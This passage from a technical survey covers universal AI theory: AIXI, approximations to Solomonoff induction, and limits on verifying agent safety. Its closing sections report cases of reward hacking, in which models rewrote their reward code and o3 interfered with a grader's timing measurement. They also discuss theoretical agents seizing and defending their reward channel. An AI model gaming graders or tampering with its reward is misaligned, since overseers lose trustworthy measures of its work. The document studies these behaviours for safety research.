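Later work on language models tries related ideas without comparable guarantees. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the learnt reward pessimistic and reports good performance from policies with a large KL divergence from the starting model. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) keeps the KL limit but tightens it for high-risk training examples. This limit protects only against behaviour that the reference model is already very unlikely to produce.

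### No procedure works for every program

Some researchers think that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues this from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Safety is such a property, so no algorithm can certify every safe program and reject every unsafe one.

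Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the function that adds one to a number. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes this function, but it is easy to prove that the program "read a number, add one, print the result" does. Similarly, a designer can write a program together with a proof about it, rather than having to judge whatever program turns up. The theorems about BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are proofs of this sort. Those agents are incomputable as defined, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them, but the same reasoning holds for a computable agent designed with a proof in mind.

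Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no test can correctly predict the safety of every agent that runs programs as tools. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. A test that worked for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. They also show that for any method of predicting safety, there is an agent that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. However, a designer can choose not to build either kind of agent.

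Two of their other results matter more to a designer. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, safety is decidable, but deciding it is PSPACE-complete in general, so every known method takes impractically long in the worst case. Two agents that are each safe alone may also be unsafe together, so separate safety proofs do not automatically cover the group.

Rice's theorem doesn't guarantee that every safe program can be proved safe, either. Gumbau Mezquita also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in such a system and does harm only if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is safe, but the system can't prove it. A designer can avoid writing this program too, but someone who has to certify a system that wasn't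 designed with a proof in mind can't choose what the program does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rightly notes that such results count against a general procedure for certifying alignment but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a fixed system may be verifiable at a given moment, but much of his case rests on self-modification. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and is therefore no longer general, can have a lasting certificate. That conclusion is too strong for some properties, because a fixed outer program can delete a forbidden command from everything an inner program prints, however the inner program rewrites itself. He fairly counts such shields as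 a sacrifice of generality, and blocking one command falls far short of preventing harm. The problem doesn't arise in the proofs about BoMAI and the pessimistic agent, because neither agent can rewrite itself in the model its proof uses.

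## Do results about AIXI hold for systems that can be built?

AIXI and the agents in these safety proofs are incomputable as defined. Engineers can build only approximations, so a theorem about the ideal agent helps them only if it also holds for the approximation. Some theorems do, but in others the part that matters for safety no longer holds.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Some incomputable functions are harder to approach than others. A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\varphi$ produces a series of guesses that settle on the right answer:

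$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x).$$

A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it. Someone can stop the program at any time and take its latest guess, but nobody knows how good that guess is. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that limit computability is the highest level an ordinary computer can approach. Anything above it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Leike therefore argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable.

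*On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* proves that AIXI is not limit computable. It also shows that for any margin $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a limit computable agent whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The margin helps when two actions are nearly tied. If a program's estimates for both approach 0.6, the lead may pass back and forth forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that sticks with its current choice until the other action leads by more than a fixed margin eventually stops switching.

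Whether a program can approach a near-optimal AIXI depends on how the agent adds up its reward. Hutter's original definition leaves out any reward that an environment program gives before it stops producing output, which also changed how the agent valued death. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that if an agent using Hutter's definition discounts rewards over an infinite future, then for some universal machines even a near-optimal policy cannot be computed without a halting oracle. A program can approach a near-optimal agent that instead counts each reward as it arrives.

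A nearly optimal agent may also behave differently from AIXI. In the two-button example, AIXI presses the right button first and expects a total of about 1.57, while always pressing left is worth 1.5. An agent allowed to fall 0.1 short of the best total can therefore press left for ever and never explore.

The same applies to tampering. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, could earn 1 by seizing its reward channel, and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to that working. Investigating is worth at most 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent allowed to fall 0.001 short of the optimal value can ignore the possibility. Once the agent is sure that tampering works, the gain is 0.4, and it can no longer ignore tampering and stay within that margin. Claims about what AIXI does therefore carry over to near-optimal agents only when the action makes a large difference to value.

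### Programs that approximate AIXI

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers every program up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXItl uses a program only if it has found a formal proof that the program never overestimates its reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate among those programs. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits that has such a proof.

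The computation time per turn grows as $t\cdot2^l$. At a program length of 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, there are roughly $1.3\times10^{30}$ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action, and each extra bit doubles the time. The search for proofs takes additional time.

Veness and colleagues built a usable approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which predict the next percept from recent history, and they searched a random sample of possible futures instead of all of them. The agent learnt tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. AIXIjs, a 2017 demonstration by John Aslanides, runs several universal agents in small grid worlds in a web browser.

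These programs show that AIXI's formula can guide a working design. But their hypothesis classes are tiny, so we can infer little about them from theorems about a mixture over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that universal AI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They think training a large neural network to predict is a more promising route.

### How a small average error can hide a large one

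Suppose engineers generate each training sequence by choosing a source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$ and letting it produce the data. A network trained to predict these sequences gets the lowest average log loss if its forecasts match the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\nu$. If the sources are all computable environments and the weights favour short programs, the perfectly trained network is Solomonoff's predictor. Training builds the Bayesian updating into the network, so nobody has to list the hypotheses or apply Bayes's rule.

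No real network is perfectly trained. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens to the guarantees when a learnt predictor $\rho$ only comes close. They measure closeness by

$$\eta=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right].$$

This is the extra log loss, in bits, that the network suffers over a whole sequence, averaged over the training distribution. They then measure how well the network does in one particular environment $\mu$ by adding up its squared errors:

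$$S(\mu,\rho)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{a}\big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\rho(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2.$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible next symbols and $x_{<t}$ is the data so far. If the next symbol is certain to be 1 and the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability, that step adds 0.5. If the network gives all the probability to 0, the step adds 2.

The two measures average over different things. $\eta$ averages over everything the mixture considers possible, while $S$ looks only at what happens in $\mu$. Li and Teng prove that

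$$S(\mu,\rho)\le1.097\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right),$$

where 1.097 is the rounded value of $e\ln2/(e-1)$. The first term is the familiar one, which grows only in proportion to the environment's complexity. The second divides the network's average shortfall by the environment's prior weight. That weight is roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the penalty can grow exponentially with complexity.

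The last column gives the worst-case extra error for a network that is only 0.001 bits worse than the ideal over a whole sequence. The worst case is described below.

| Prior weight of the environment | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the network | Extra error in a constructed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 6.9 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 13.9 | 1,172 | 524 |
| $2^{-30}$ | 20.8 | 1.18 million | 536,870 |

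The constructed case shows that the large figures don't come only from loose mathematics. Suppose an environment of weight $2^{-20}$ prints a distinctive opening and then zeros for ever, and assume for simplicity that no other environment in the mixture starts the same way. After that opening, the exact mixture gives every zero probability 1. If the network is changed to treat the next 1,048 symbols as coin tosses, each of those forecasts adds one bit of loss. Only about one training sequence in a million starts this way, so the average loss rises by just under 0.001 bits. In the environment itself, the opening always occurs, and the network makes 1,048 useless forecasts with a total squared error of 524.

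Li and Teng prove that a universal mixture contains infinitely many environments where a penalty of this order is possible, however small $\eta$ is. They also prove that the extra squared error, averaged over the training weights, is at most $\ln2\cdot\eta$, or about 0.0007 here. The two results are compatible because an error of 524 in an environment of weight $2^{-20}$ adds 0.0005 to the average. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and fail badly in a rare environment.

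The theorems describe what a predictor with a given $\eta$ might do. They don't show that training tends to put the errors in the worst places. The total error in each environment is also finite, so the forecasts eventually become accurate, though possibly only after millions of mistakes.

A network trained on one universal machine's measure of simplicity may also do poorly on another's. If program lengths on the two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, the factor multiplying $\eta$ can reach $4^c$, which is about a million when $c$ is ten.

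One remedy is to train more on rare environments that matter. If a family of tasks makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the penalty averaged over the family is of order $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. Another remedy is to train on a power of the log loss, which gives more weight to large losses. Squaring the log loss replaces a term of order $\eta/w_\mu$ with its square root, but adds a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. Both remedies still require engineers to make $\eta$ small in practice, and the first also requires them to know which rare tasks matter.

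Li and Teng's main theorem assumes that the network's total shortfall stays below $\eta$ even on infinite sequences, which no single computable predictor can manage against a universal mixture. An adversary can run the predictor and always print a symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 62.5 per cent. If the predictor is computable, so is the adversary's sequence, and the mixture therefore gives that sequence some positive weight $w$. After $H$ symbols the shortfall is at least $0.678\,wH-1$ bits, which grows without limit as $H$ increases. Li and Teng's bounds still hold for sequences of a fixed length, so engineers can use them only up to that length.

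Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised themselves. The construction behind the table is simple enough to check by hand.

### When predictions guide actions

Unlike a passive predictor, an agent that plans with a predictor affects what it observes next, and it may steer towards situations where the predictor's forecasts are too favourable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case for agents with a fixed number of steps.

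The training data now depend on a behaviour policy $\beta$, the rule that chose the actions while the data were being collected. $\eta$ covers only the situations that $\beta$ produces. The agent later follows another policy $\pi$, which may reach some of those situations far more often. Suwandi writes $\kappa$ for the largest such ratio, and proves that

$$S(\mu,\rho)\le2\ln2\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

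Suppose the training policy took a branch in one episode out of 1,000 and the deployed agent always takes it, so $\kappa$ is 1,000. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the environment has weight $2^{-20}$, the limit rises from 1,172 to about 1.45 million. Each step can add at most 2, so the bound is uninformative for episodes shorter than about 727,000 steps.

The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If nothing the agent has seen distinguishes its environment from the others, all of them produce its situation, and only $\kappa$ matters. The two multiply fully when the agent is on a rarely explored branch and its history has already revealed that it is in a rare environment. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments in a universal mixture can impose a penalty of this order. For each of them, some computable predictor makes the errors, so the problem doesn't come from allowing incomputable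 predictors.

For example, suppose a safe button gives a reward of 1 half the time, and another button gives the same reward nine times in ten. The training policy pressed only the safe button, and the network wrongly expects the other to give a reward one time in ten. The network's training error is zero, yet the agent keeps pressing the safe button and gets 0.4 less reward per round, on average, than it would from the other. The dogmatic prior trapped AIXI in the same way, but here the false belief comes from gaps in the training data.

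A planner can also seek out the network's one mistake. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons 20 times before it receives a reward. Every sequence of presses has an expected reward of 0.5, except for 20 lefts in a row, which has 0.25. The network predicts 0.75 for that sequence and predicts all the others correctly. A training policy that presses at random produces 20 lefts about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the network's average loss per episode. The planner still chooses 20 lefts every time, because that sequence has the highest predicted reward.

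For rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi gives a more practical bound on how far the network can misjudge a policy:

$$\left|V_\xi^\pi-V_\rho^\pi\right|\le\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

The designer chooses a number $c$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the policy enters a situation more than $c$ times as common under that policy as in training. With $c=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.001$, the error is at most about 0.069. This bound is much better than the one on prediction error, but it covers only the network's error relative to the ideal mixture, which may be wrong about the true environment.

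Even an error of 0.069 can make a safety design unworkable. Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic agent believes that rewards, which are at most 1, could be as low as $-L$, and a mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1. If a network approximates this agent, its error in value scales with the width of the reward range. If $L$ is 99 and the bound of 0.069 covers every policy the agent might choose, the network's estimate can be wrong by up to 6.9. To be sure of calling the mentor whenever the ideal agent would, the network must call whenever its estimate is below 5.9. It therefore always calls, because no estimate can exceed the maximum reward of 1. The network can make some decisions without the mentor only if the error is below 0.02, or below about two millionths if $L$ is a million.

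A larger $L$ also changes which policies the agent prefers, so Suwandi doesn't conclude that it makes the agent less safe. An agent that calls the mentor at the right times can still make unsafe decisions when it acts alone. In one example, the ideal agent and the learnt one never call the mentor, and their predictions are almost identical. But because two actions are nearly tied, one agent chooses an action that always succeeds and the other chooses one that always fails.

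The guarantees are weakest in unusual situations, which often matter most for safety. If a history occurs in one training episode out of 10,000, an average shortfall of 0.001 bits per episode allows a shortfall of 10 bits after that history. These proofs also assume that forecast probabilities sum to one, so they don't automatically cover AIXI, whose forecast probabilities can sum to less than one.

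### Are language models approximations of Solomonoff's predictor?

Language models learn by predicting text from a huge variety of sources, much as the training argument requires. Ebtekar and colleagues think that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Some of the evidence comes from networks trained on artificial data. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), cited by Ebtekar and colleagues, generated sequences by running random programs for a limited time and trained networks to predict them. The networks learnt to adapt to new sequences as they processed them, without further training. In 2026, Cowsik and colleagues extended the method with a program generator that develops alongside the network. These experiments show that a network can learn something like universal prediction when predicting its training data requires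 it, but not that training on internet text has the same effect.

Researchers have also asked why networks that could fit almost any data tend to find patterns that hold on new data. One clue is that wide networks have disproportionately many parameter settings that compute what a much narrower network could compute. A randomly chosen setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to be a simple one. Networks' ability to approximate any function is not enough to explain this, since histograms can do that too. Ebtekar and colleagues note that narrow networks are not quite short programs, and that nobody yet knows whether the preference extends to short programs in general.

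Wan and Mei make the claim directly in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), and test a practical consequence. Their theory suggests that a model learns more from examples it is unsure about. Models did classify text better when the prompt contained such examples than when it contained ones they were already confident about, and the difference was greater for smaller models. The result is useful but only weakly supports the theory, because many accounts of learning predict that people and machines gain more from unfamiliar examples.

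A stronger test would measure $\eta$ for a real language model, but this is difficult. A model's average log loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of the data plus $\eta$. For internet text, researchers can measure the total but don't know how much of it is $\eta$, so a low loss doesn't show that $\eta$ is small. Suwandi similarly argues that neither the loss on a training set nor performance on unrelated text establishes the assumption behind the theorems, and suggests testing networks in small artificial worlds where researchers can calculate the ideal forecasts.

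Limited memory can also keep $\eta$ from falling. If a source prints a random bit and later repeats it, a model that has lost the first bit incurs one bit of log loss on the repeat, however long it is trained. Language models read only a limited stretch of text at a time, so they have the same problem whenever text before that stretch matters.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the top of a scale, so they don't need language models to be close to it. They define artificial general intelligence as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all of them. Their rough guide for superintelligence is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. AIXI lies beyond that, at the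 highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. Researchers can then study superintelligence both by extrapolating from current systems and by working out the limits that no agent can exceed.

AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so it should be compared with a network design together with its training method. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system can still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark.

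Genewein and colleagues also argue that if AIXI's ability comes mostly from prediction, and training can in principle produce a universal predictor, then adding planning to a large predictive model might lead well beyond human ability without any fundamental theoretical obstacle. They call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that shortcomings of the current approach may soon become apparent. Suwandi's examples give one reason for caution, because they show that adding a planner to a good predictor can turn a negligible error into a bad decision.

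A system can also come close to AIXI's upper bound on performance while behaving differently. In the two-button example, always pressing left gets about 95 per cent of AIXI's score, although AIXI starts by pressing right. So even if engineers knew that a system scored close to AIXI, they would also have to know what it was trying to achieve before they could conclude that it would explore, resist shutdown or tamper with its reward as AIXI would.

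### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward needn't produce a system that wants reward. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. But because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish rather than the button, this knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button.

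The objection doesn't affect the theorems about AIXI, but it counts against applying them to a trained network without further argument. One reply is that engineers may build a system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such a system pursues predicted reward by design, much as AIXI does. Suwandi's planning theorems also cover a system that chooses actions by their predicted return. Suwandi treats a network that produces actions directly as a separate case.

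Another reply accepts Turner's account of training but questions what behaviour training will produce. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and scoring before it receives any reward. If working out what the grader checks earns more reward across many tasks than doing the tasks as intended, training will strengthen that habit too. Turner denies only that this must happen, so the dispute is about what trained systems actually do.

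Language models do sometimes tamper. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery at first and more serious cheating later. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. In a small proportion of trials, the models rewrote that code, although nobody had trained them to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported another case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 instead found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and interfered with how the software measured time.

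These cases support one prediction of the formal model fairly well, namely that a capable agent may pursue its score instead of the task if it can access whatever produces the score. But the software that scores a test, as in o3's case, is not necessarily the source of the reward in training. The models may have valued a high score, or they may have exploited graders out of a habit learned in training, with no further aim. Turner's account fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

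The more alarming predictions can't yet be tested with the available evidence. Cohen's agent takes lasting control of its reward and defends it against everyone who might interfere. That makes sense only for an agent with a very long horizon and a workable plan, and an agent can cheat on a test without either. The theorems about behaviour in the limit are even harder to test, because any finite record of behaviour is compatible with them. Seeing an agent leave its reward channel alone also proves little, because AIXI itself does this when it expects to gain too little from investigating the channel.

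Researchers could test Turner's objection more directly by changing what earns the reward. They would train a system until it reliably does a task for a score, then let it find out, without further training, that the score now depends on something else. AIXI would switch to whatever now raised the score as soon as it was sure of the change, while a system with the habits Turner describes would keep doing the task.
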